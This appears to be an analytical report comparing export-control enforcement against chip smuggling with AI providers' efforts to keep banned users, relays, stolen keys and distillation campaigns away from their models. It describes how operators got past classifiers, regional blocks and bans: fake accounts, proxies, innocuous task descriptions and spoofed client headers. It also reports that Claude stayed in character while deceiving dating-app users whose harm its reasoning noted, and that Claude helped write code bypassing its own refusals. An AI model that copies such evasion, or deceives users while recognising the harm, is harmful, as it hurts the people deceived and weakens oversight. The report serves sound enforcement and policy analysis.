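China and Hong Kong mattered more than Russia's smaller neighbours in the diversion of electronics. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) used records of individual shipments into Russia, which can name the manufacturer as well as the seller. They estimated that Russia imported $8.77 billion of "battlefield goods", the items most important to its weapons, in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions. Nearly half of these goods by value were products of companies based in the countries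 imposing the controls, though many of the items were made and sold elsewhere.

The 10% fall is in the amount spent, and Russia was paying more for each item, so the quantity it bought fell by more than 10%. In 2025, researchers at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies reported that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia had risen by 87% between 2021 and 2024, while prices for the same kinds of goods sold to other countries had risen by 9%. China's exports of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76% in value over that period while the quantity fell by 13%, so the price roughly doubled.

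If spending falls by 10% while prices rise by half, the quantity falls by 40%. This calculation shouldn't be applied directly to the $8.77 billion, because the studies cover different goods and periods. But it shows how a control can leave the target with less equipment for its money even when many goods evade it. An army at war, which will pay double for a part it can't do without, may bear the extra cost much more easily than a civilian factory.

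The data have some serious weaknesses:

- Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers rely on its trading partners' figures or on shipment records from commercial suppliers, which may be incomplete.
- Customs codes are broad. One code can cover a chip for a washing machine and a chip for a missile.
- A smuggler who puts a false code on a shipment disappears from the controlled category altogether.
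- A higher price per kilogram may mean that Russia bought better products, and some of the increase reflects payment problems caused by financial sanctions.
- Kazakhstan and its neighbours had reasons of their own to import more, including the arrival of people and businesses that had left Russia.

Most of these problems affect estimates of quantity more than the finding that Russia paid a premium. The premium is also the effect most worth looking for in model access, because a provider that can't keep banned users out may still make access more expensive, slower or less reliable for them.

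### Do penalties deter?

Under the main export-control law, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Without a criminal trial, BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

A seller who thinks only about money weighs the expected penalty against the profit. If the profit is a fraction *m* of the sale price, the fine is *f* times the sale price and the chance of paying it is *p*, the sale loses money on average when *p* is greater than *m*/*f*. Seagate's $300 million fine was about 0.27 times its sales to Huawei, and Applied's fine was twice its sales to SMIC. The table applies those two ratios to invented profit margins.

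| Profit as a share of the price | Chance of a fine needed to deter, at Seagate's ratio | Chance needed at Applied's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 5% |
| 20% | 73% | 10% |
| 30% | No chance is high enough | 15% |

BIS estimated that Seagate's penalty was more than twice its net profit from the sales. At that ratio, a seller would break even on average if the chance of being caught were a little under one half. Seagate sold openly, so its chance of being caught was high, but a fine at that level would probably be too small to deter a hidden scheme. This calculation leaves out prison, legal costs, lost reputation and the delay before payment. Of these, prison probably matters most to an individual.

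Officials have also thought that penalties were too low. In June 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then head of enforcement at BIS, told his staff to seek heavier penalties in serious cases and ended settlements in which companies neither admitted nor denied the conduct. The $324 million in penalties that Kessler reported for 2025 exceeded the roughly $191 million that Congress gave all of BIS for that fiscal year, but was only about an eighth of the value of the servers sold to Company-1.

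If prosecutors have quoted them fairly, the messages in the Supermicro-linked case are rare evidence of how people react to the risk of arrest. In March 2025, an executive at Company-1 sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and told him, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure the executive and kept asking about orders. In August, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of further arrests. According to Gerut, he replied with sobbing emojis and continued working with the other two.

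The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted more chip sales from 13 May 2025. Liaw allegedly urged Company-1 to speed up its orders before that date, and the $510 million of diverted servers went to China in the weeks around it. A provider that announces a restriction months ahead could cause a similar rush, especially if customers can save what they get from the model.

These messages can't show how many people prosecutions deter, because they come from people who read about the arrests and carried on. Prosecutors have no texts to quote from traders who read about the same arrests and decided not to get involved.

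### What the number of cases leaves out

Smuggling cases are becoming more common. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over exports of AI servers to China, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). In early October, US prosecutors charged a Californian with sending $300 million of servers to China, Constantin reports. The rise in cases could mean that smuggling has increased, that investigators have got better at finding it, or that BIS and the Justice Department are spending more time on it.

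Counting cases can't separate those explanations, because the total amount of smuggling is unknown. Suppose investigators uncover 10 schemes in one year and 20 the next. The detection rate has doubled if there were 100 schemes in both years, but halved if the number of schemes rose from 100 to 400.

Outside estimates are correspondingly vague. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggled chips could therefore be a minor problem or a large part of China's supply.

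The cases that reach court are also unlikely to be typical. Prosecutors need documents, witnesses and a defendant they can arrest, so they will tend to prosecute schemes that grew large, used American companies or left messages on phones. The alleged Supermicro scheme had all of these features. A broker who buys 30 servers through a cousin's company may never attract attention. The court cases may not show the worst failures either, since competent smugglers are less likely to be caught.

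### What carries over to model access

Company-1 was useful because it was a believable buyer of Nvidia servers. The firm that Bloomberg's sources identified as Company-1 had announced a small data centre in Bangkok and plans for a Thai AI cloud, but the amount it ordered did not seem to fit those plans. Model providers can likewise compare a customer's stated business with its usage, and they can keep doing so after the sale. If a startup says that its 200 clients use a research assistant during office hours, but traffic is heavy at every hour of the day, the provider should ask why. The traffic might come from scheduled jobs, or from several thousand people whom the startup has never mentioned.

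Someone outside the sales staff has to be able to ask that question and keep shipments on hold until it is answered. Supermicro's compliance team stopped shipments to Company-1 twice and let them resume both times. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang influenced who carried out the first audit. A separate compliance team is therefore not enough if a senior salesperson can choose the investigator or overrule the result. Liaw also sat on the board, which made the usual advice to escalate a concern less useful.

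The false leases passed as evidence because they matched the orders, and the stickers matched the shipping records, but all of it came from people who wanted the sale to go through. In a separate case described by the Department of Justice, three people allegedly tried to buy chips for China in 2023. When one wrote that the seller needed more details about their company, its customers and its revenue, another replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. At least one of their deals still collapsed, and an Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. Asking for documents hinders some buyers and produces lies that prosecutors can use later. But to verify the documents, the seller needs a source the buyer doesn't control, such as the landlord named in a lease.

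Blocks also moved trade elsewhere. Russian buyers turned to sellers in China and Hong Kong, and prosecutors say a changing group of brokers served Company-1's Chinese customers. Each change took money or time, which is probably why Russia paid so much more for controlled goods. A server smuggler who loses a front company needs another with a bank account, an import history and a warehouse, and perhaps 100 people to fill the warehouse with replicas. Replacing a banned API account could take very little money or time, since the user may need only a new email address and another payment card.

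## What providers' misuse reports show about resellers and relays

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better, and to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated the request and found a platform through which dozens of life scientists were using Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

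The platform sent its traffic through American servers to get around the regional block, and through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. Its developers also used Claude for their own work, through grey-market resellers and accounts under invented names. They had built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and alerted other AI companies and government authorities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The developers also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive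 models. They got Claude to write much of the code by giving it an innocuous description of the task.

So the operator lost a few days and some accounts to the ban. The classifier was more effective because it blocked every exchange about the grant application, but the scientists could then take such questions to models with weaker safeguards. Claude also kept giving editorial help with the research. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the *New York Times* that the company didn't know whether anyone intended to make a weapon. He added that such research at a military institution was concerning.

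Anthropic published this case in September with several dozen others it had disrupted since December 2025. It warns that these are the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. They can therefore show how a relay works and how a ban can fail, but not how common relays or failed bans are.

### Requests that looked harmless one at a time

In another of the biology cases, an account that looked like it belonged to a single customer was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Somebody had opened the account with a random email address shortly before using it, and connected through American servers that hid their location. One of the customers used the Opus 5 model to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because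 it was about ways of weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help somebody strengthen one.

Anthropic discovered the relay by tracing the operator's logins to proxy servers that a group of already banned accounts had also used, and it banned the operator's account too. The link between accounts was more useful here than anything in the text. Most of the relay's other customers may have been doing nothing of concern.

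In the dating-app case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users under the names of more than 4,700 invented people. About three in four profiles were artificial. Paid workers ran the others and took the video calls that might otherwise have exposed the scheme. The studio accessed Claude through Chinese resellers and rotated among throwaway accounts.

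Each call to Claude looked like a request to play a character, which lawful companion apps also make. No single exchange showed that the users were paying and thought they were talking to real people. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's written reasoning identified the harm, but the reply stayed in character.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the studio, but it says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts from such proxy networks. The way the studio bought access was therefore probably easier to detect than how it used the models. Anthropic banned the accounts, including those of the studio's employees. It also shared its findings with Apple, Google and the AI companies whose models the studio had used for other jobs, such as making profile pictures.

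A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, who reached Claude through a VPN, made even more routine requests. The manager asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. One enquiry was about buying German magnetometers through a distributor in China, supposedly for civilian medical work. Anthropic concluded that the goods were probably for Russian government and defence customers.

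BIS tries to catch this kind of diversion with end-user statements and visits. Anthropic had better evidence than an exporter would have had, because the manager used Claude to write both the false claims to suppliers about the end user and the truthful internal briefings to the director of the bureau. In the briefings, the manager named the European controls, acknowledged that direct supply was impossible and described the route through a third country. Anthropic banned the account and set up monitoring for new ones.

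OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which people running invented American and Chinese immigrant personas asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how the operation tried to stay hidden. Office work like this gives a provider good evidence, but only if people do all of it with one model. If the Russian manager had written the briefings with a model on the bureau's own computers, Anthropic would have seen only a user trying to buy magnetometers.

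### When the account closes but the work survives

A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three missile and rocket programmes. It ran several copies of Claude Code at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group hid what the software was for and split the work between sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests.

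The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons work, but doesn't say how the group had obtained its accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to government and industry partners. By then the group had built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude.

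In Mali, a single subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the subscriber, which stopped further design work but not the surveillance, because the platform runs on the service's own premises with local AI models.

The dating studio depended on Claude much more, because it needed a new answer for almost every message. If it couldn't get more accounts or another model, its invented people would have stopped replying the day it lost access.

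### Stolen keys and counterfeit resellers

A relay operator can use stolen API keys instead of opening accounts. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and for a month relied entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The owners had left the keys exposed in publicly available software. The activist rotated among them, which mixed the attack traffic with the owners' own requests. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist got inside at least 14.

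Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal stole keys for several providers from an AI company's testing system, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Anthropic stresses that these criminals stole the keys from its customers and did not break into its systems.

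A stolen key weakens identity checks, contracts and monitoring. The account's real owner may have passed every identity check. Under the contract, the owner is also responsible for all activity on the account, even though the owner is the victim. Monitoring may detect a sudden change in behaviour, but blocking the key interrupts an innocent company's product. Anthropic banned the ShinyHunters associates' own accounts and contacted victims. It doesn't say how it noticed that somebody other than the owner was using a key, or how long that usually takes.

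Thieves also sell stolen keys to brokers, who supply unauthorised resellers, who use each key until it stops working. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their real Anthropic credentials. It then sold those credentials to other resellers.

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a similar trade, in which attackers use professional intermediary software and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to premium models, partly by cycling through free trials. Google also analysed Android malware that sends requests to its Gemini model. The operators can replace the malware's API keys remotely, a precaution against Google blocking them. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

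### An audit of what relays actually supply

Customers of a relay can't see which model answers them. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to check from outside. It uses obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model gives the same answer each time but other models often give a different one. The answer can be wrong, as long as the model repeats it. Well-known facts, such as the capital of France, are less useful because other models give the same answer.

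The procedure has three steps:

- Ask the official model for many such facts, repeat the questions under different settings, and keep those with stable answers.
- Ask the official model once more and count how often it disagrees with its own recorded answers.
- Put the same questions to the relay, and flag it if it disagrees significantly more often than the official model did.

The test for Claude Opus 4.6 used 681 questions, and the official model's own answers differed between runs on 4.3% of them. To allow for chance, the test flagged a relay only if its answers differed from the official model's on about 8% or more. One service's answers differed on 19.7% and another's on 47.9%.

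In controlled trials with 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions that could have saved a reseller money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. Fang and colleagues then tested 28 endpoints (one model as sold by one service) across six relay services. Seven did not match the advertised model. Six of these were advertised as Claude and one as GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. None of the six endpoints advertised as GPT-5.4 failed.

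Two of the seven flagged endpoints were close to the threshold. If all 28 had been genuine, the test would have flagged at most one or two by chance on average, so some of the mismatches are almost certainly real. But a flag doesn't show why an endpoint differs. The obvious explanation is a cheaper model, and the results for the two Claude models support it. Across seven services that sold both cheap and upgraded tiers, the cheap tiers disagreed with the official answers about 16% of the time and the upgraded tiers 5% to 8%.

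This failure rate is lower than the 11 in 24 that Zhang and colleagues found at three services. But the two teams tested different services and models, and neither drew a random sample, so the lower rate doesn't show that relays have become more honest.

### Distillation and the 151 million exchanges

Some relay customers want Claude's answers for distillation, which means training another model to imitate them. AI companies routinely distill their own models, because a smaller model can learn to do much of what a larger one does at lower cost. Anthropic objects to companies that distill Claude secretly, through false accounts and against its terms.

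Distillation is also a more lasting threat to end-use restrictions than any single misuse, because the safeguards around Claude don't carry over to the distilled copy, and whoever runs that copy can use it for anything. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects.

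Anthropic attributes campaigns since February 2026 to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the table also shows a daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
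| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Forwarded its own users' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Forwarded some users' requests and collected reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Collected and cleaned reasoning for its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Replayed its users' sessions through Claude |

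Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured. On its busiest day, more than 3,500 fake accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges, an average of about 860 per account. A busy coding agent might make as many, so no account needed to stand out by volume. Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, apparently because several companies were buying from the same relays.

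Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, used relays to pass some of its customers' Kimi requests to Claude, and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 false accounts. One customer, whom Anthropic links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about a person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek identified users calling its models through agent harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and forwarded some of their requests to Claude.

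Those customers had not agreed to Anthropic's usage policy and did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic received the text of their requests but had no relationship with them. If Moonshot's false accounts had passed as ordinary businesses, Anthropic might have blamed Moonshot for the surveillance or never learned that Moonshot was involved.

A company can also collect Claude's answers without sending any requests itself. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a relay that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the relay's customers to generate training data for it.

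Anthropic has responded by trying to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts so that it can act against all of them together. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the original. IT Brief New Zealand's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) reports that Google also saw more attempts to copy its models through ordinary API access.

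### The US advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory on the same subject. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026). They alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions, as MeriTalk reports. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, in a passage that CyberScoop quotes. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

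Of the six companies the agencies name, only StepFun is missing from Anthropic's report, which also lists Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap between the lists strengthens the case somewhat, because the agencies cover four American developers and have their own sources. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory may rest partly on the same evidence. The advisory's figure of "millions of interactions" is also too vague to check against Anthropic's totals.

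The accused companies' side is largely missing. Neither The Next Web's account of Anthropic's report nor CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* includes a reply from any of them. In April, a White House memo accused entities mainly based in China of industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and The Next Web reports that Beijing also rejected the September advisory. These general denials don't address the specific allegation that Moonshot sold Claude's answers as Kimi's, which Moonshot's records could help confirm or refute.

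### What 832 bans reveal

The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are a broader sample than the September cases, but not a random one. Anthropic banned other accounts for malicious cyber activity in the same year, but Guru and colleagues chose these because there was enough information about them to classify the techniques used. The sample therefore probably leaves out people who were careful or whom Anthropic stopped early.

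Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. A provider can therefore catch some attackers before they reach a victim, which BIS rarely manages with a diverted chip. But the provider often has to judge people by what they seem to be preparing.

Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the banned accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. They think attackers have moved towards riskier work, but say better detection may explain part of the rise. If detection improved mainly for hands-on intrusions, the average risk of banned accounts would rise even if attackers' behaviour had not changed.

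Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. This share may be high partly because Anthropic can see more of what happens in a harness it runs. But running the harness did not prevent the misuse. People who used only the chatbot, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores, so the choice of interface was a weak indicator of how dangerous somebody was.

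Guru and colleagues treat each account as one actor, which could mislead. The September report describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false political news. If the sample of 832 includes similar people, there are fewer attackers than accounts, and the habits of people who open many accounts are overrepresented.

### Who came back

Banned users return often enough that both Anthropic and OpenAI plan for it. Besides the research platform and Alibaba, Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to try again and has built detectors for that person's habits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. OpenAI also told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its own platform, and the tip led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya that was also using Claude.

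Anthropic doesn't say whether the people behind the dating apps, the Yemeni weapons programmes, the Russian procurement scheme or the relay with a dozen customers returned. They may have given up, moved to another company's model or opened new accounts that Anthropic hasn't linked to them. A provider only knows about a return when it recognises the person, so the number of known returns is a minimum.

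Anthropic tries to ban every account it can link to an actor, to make it harder for the actor to return. These bans can also block legitimate work. A small Russian team that was building software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs. Few people would object to banning all nine, but a similar rule would be harsher on a company with one dishonest employee.

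Safeguards that apply to everyone don't depend on identifying the user. In two cases, strong safeguards reduced what users could get from Anthropic's best model, even though Anthropic had failed to keep those users out. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought they were less well protected. In the other case, a researcher spent weeks planning risky bird flu experiments with Claude, but Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to its weakest models.

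That approach wouldn't have stopped the Russian procurement manager, because Anthropic couldn't block everyone's price enquiries about magnetometers.

The user can also switch to another provider's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Cooperation between organizations helps with this, and some of the best leads came from outside the company that acted on them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a Cambodian fraud network, and a research group tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. WhatsApp and the research group had seen messages or broadcasts that an AI provider normally can't see.

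### How far outsiders can check the reports

Anthropic had reasons to publish these particular cases. It competes with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and accusing them may encourage the US government to act against them. Anthropic also concludes from the biology cases that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities, and it was already moving towards such programmes.

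But the report includes several details that are awkward for Anthropic. Claude helped write the code that bypassed its own refusals, supported Chinese police surveillance across many sessions without any intervention, and kept impersonating people to users who disclosed serious illness. A company that only wanted to look competent would probably have left those details out. The bans and the operators' efforts to evade them are also hard to explain unless Anthropic is enforcing its rules.

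Anthropic doesn't publish how many accounts it reviewed, how many bans it reversed or how much misuse it estimates it missed. The closest thing to a survey is a 30-day sweep of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, in which Anthropic found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't say how it selected that activity or how many of the projects it judged dangerous, so the sweep can't be used to estimate how common misuse is among all its users.

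The attributions vary in strength. Anthropic has only low confidence that the person behind an operation against Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, but high confidence in its distillation findings. Outsiders can check a few cases. Some text that Claude wrote for Russian state media matches a published post word for word, and a surveillance product resembles one that journalists described in 2023 from a leaked brochure. In the biology cases, Anthropic withholds the countries, institutions and techniques for a good reason, to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong, but outsiders can't test its account without those details.

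Google's reports have a different limitation. Its investigators also respond to attacks on victims' networks, which can supply evidence of harm that no provider would see in its traffic, but connecting that evidence to an account requires the provider's logs. In May 2026, Google described an exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, judging from the style of the code. It didn't think they had used Gemini, but it could not say which model they had used or through whose account. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google has since found an attack system that exploited known flaws without human input.

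Those logs are nearly the only evidence of distillation. Anthropic publishes the number of exchanges but not its method for assigning them to companies, which matters when several companies share the same relay accounts. An independent auditor could sample the exchanges attributed to Alibaba and check whether the account records, network data and text support the attribution. Without a check like this, readers can't verify the figure of 151 million.

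## What happened when providers restricted outside harnesses in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and Google tried to control which software could call their models, regardless of who was using it. Their restrictions are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether a provider can control a harness it doesn't run. Both companies partly reversed their restrictions within the year, and neither stopped the same harnesses from calling its models with paid API keys.

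### Signing in with a subscription or using a key

Claude subscribers usually sign in to Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, through OAuth, a standard way to let a program use an account without giving it the password. The program opens Anthropic's login page and sends a client ID that identifies it. After the user logs in, Anthropic issues a token that the program attaches to its requests, and the usage counts against the subscriber's plan.

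Claude Code's client ID is meant for that program alone, and Anthropic gives outside projects no way to register their own, according to Moltis, a harness that accepts only API keys for Claude. To use a Claude subscription, an outside harness therefore had to pose as Claude Code, which was possible because a program's name is only text that it sends. VentureBeat reports that OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, sent headers that made its requests look like Claude Code's. Anthropic can look for inconsistencies, such as tools that the real Claude Code doesn't have, but it can't inspect the program on the user's computer.

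A harness that uses an API key does not need to disguise itself. The user creates the key in Anthropic's console, pastes it into any program and pays for each token.

Claude Code also sends telemetry, which is automatic reporting on how the program is running. In 2025 Anthropic's documentation said this telemetry measured speed, reliability and patterns of use, did not include code or file paths, and could be turned off by users. Such data can help an engineer tell whether the model or the client caused a failure, but it would do little to establish whether somebody had permission to scan twelve machines. Any evidence of that permission is in the messages, which Anthropic receives from every harness.

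### Anthropic blocks, charges and relents

Around 9 January 2026, Anthropic began rejecting subscription requests from programs posing as Claude Code. Rejected requests returned a message that the credential was only for Claude Code. OpenCode and Clawdbot (later renamed OpenClaw) stopped connecting properly. One developer posted a patch the same day that he expected to work "for a while", according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

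In February, Anthropic wrote the rule into its terms, which allowed subscription sign-in only for Claude Code and the Claude.ai website. Even tools built with Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a kit for making agents, could not use it. *A Claude Code Subscription Is Not a Developer Credential* (2026) recounts that OpenCode removed its built-in Claude sign-in on 19 March in a change it labelled legal compliance.

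The January block evidently didn't stop everyone, because Anthropic cut off OpenClaw again in April. Late on a Friday, Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover tools like OpenClaw, starting Saturday, 4 April. Some users faced bills up to 50 times as high, according to The Next Web (2026).

In May, Anthropic said it would bring outside tools back to its paid plans, with a separate monthly credit to limit their use. Many subscribers objected, and some said they were moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* describes. Anthropic paused this change on 15 June. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that third-party apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits. Since 7 October, some plans have also included monthly API credits, which subscribers should be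 able to spend through an outside harness.

OpenClaw's documentation says that Anthropic staff have told the project its use of Claude Code logins is allowed again. OpenClaw now usually starts the genuine Claude Code program on the user's computer and passes it instructions, and Claude Code handles the login. The harness never reads the login tokens in this setup, according to OpenClaw's *Anthropic* page.

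Anthropic's written terms are harder to reconcile with some of what OpenClaw supports. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids developers from collecting or storing Claude.ai credentials, or routing requests through individual plans on behalf of their users. Yet OpenClaw also lets users paste in a long-lived subscription token, which it stores. Requests made with that token include a Claude Code version number, and if Anthropic rejects the version as too old, OpenClaw switches to the newer one given in the rejection and retries. Anthropic staff may have approved this too, but a permission that appears only in OpenClaw's documentation is a weak basis for a product, and OpenClaw itself recommends API keys for production use.

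### Google's bans and OpenAI's welcome

In February, Google acted against users of Antigravity, its coding product. Varun Mohan, who works on Antigravity, wrote that "malicious usage" had greatly degraded the service and that Google had needed a quick way to shut off that usage. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* describes it as heavy consumption of Gemini tokens through tools such as OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, responded that OpenClaw would drop support for Google.

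A copy of Google's earlier Antigravity terms gives OpenClaw as an example of a breach that could justify suspension. Google replaced those terms on 1 December, and developers may now run the unmodified Antigravity client from other harnesses, with or without its normal interface. Google still forbids copying the login token into another program, offering the models through a raw proxy, and pooling accounts (Copes, 2026, *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*).

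Google had apparently interpreted its old terms in much the same way. A developer posting as shindgew asked on Google's forum about building an editor that would start the official client, and was told that this complied and that the rule targeted harvested credentials, reverse-engineered interfaces and proxies serving many customers.

OpenAI took the opposite approach from the start. By 10 January it had worked with OpenCode on a release that accepted ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenClaw's *OAuth* lists OpenAI's sign-in as explicitly supported outside Codex. The harness receives an account identifier with the token, so OpenAI can allow the outside tool and still identify the subscriber.

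By early December, the three companies had settled on these positions:

| How an outside harness connects | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid API key | Allowed throughout | Allowed throughout | Allowed throughout |
| Subscription, through the provider's unmodified client | Allowed, according to OpenClaw | Allowed since 1 December under the Antigravity terms | Allowed |
| Subscription, with the harness holding the login token | Forbidden to developers in the written terms, but OpenClaw still supports it | Forbidden | Allowed |

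The case in the middle row limits what Anthropic or Google can learn by authenticating the client. The provider can receive a request from its genuine client, complete with telemetry, while another program decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer.

### Cost, capacity and the commercial charge

Anthropic gave different reasons at different times. In January, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that outside harnesses produced unusual traffic without telemetry, which made it harder to debug problems, set rate limits and help users. Users also blamed Claude for failures that a harness had caused. In April, Cherny emphasised capacity and said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

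Missing telemetry can't be the main reason for the restriction, though it is a reasonable complaint. Anthropic recommends that outside harnesses use an API key, and harnesses that do so don't send Claude Code's telemetry either. The important difference is that API customers pay for every token.

The cost explanation is better supported. One Hacker News user estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices, compared with $200 for the top subscription. *A Claude Code Subscription Is Not a Developer Credential* puts heavy use of Claude's Opus model at about $200 a day.

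Critics asked why this mattered when the plans already had usage limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 subscribers each pay $200 a month, and that 90 of them use $100 of computing while ten use $1,000. Anthropic receives $20,000 and spends $19,000. If 20 of the 90 lighter users connect an agent that runs overnight until it reaches the limit, the cost rises to $37,000, although nobody has exceeded the limit. A flat price depends on most subscribers staying well below their limits, and an agent can keep running without a break.

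Harnesses also differ in how much they cost to serve. Because each call resends the conversation, Anthropic stores the part it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. At current Opus 5.5 prices, 200,000 tokens cost $0.80 to process from scratch and $0.04 to reuse. A harness that keeps changing the start of the conversation loses most of that saving. Longform.social reports that Cherny said he had contributed code to OpenClaw to improve this reuse, and that he called the restriction a matter of "engineering constraints". His contributions are hard to reconcile with a plan to destroy OpenClaw.

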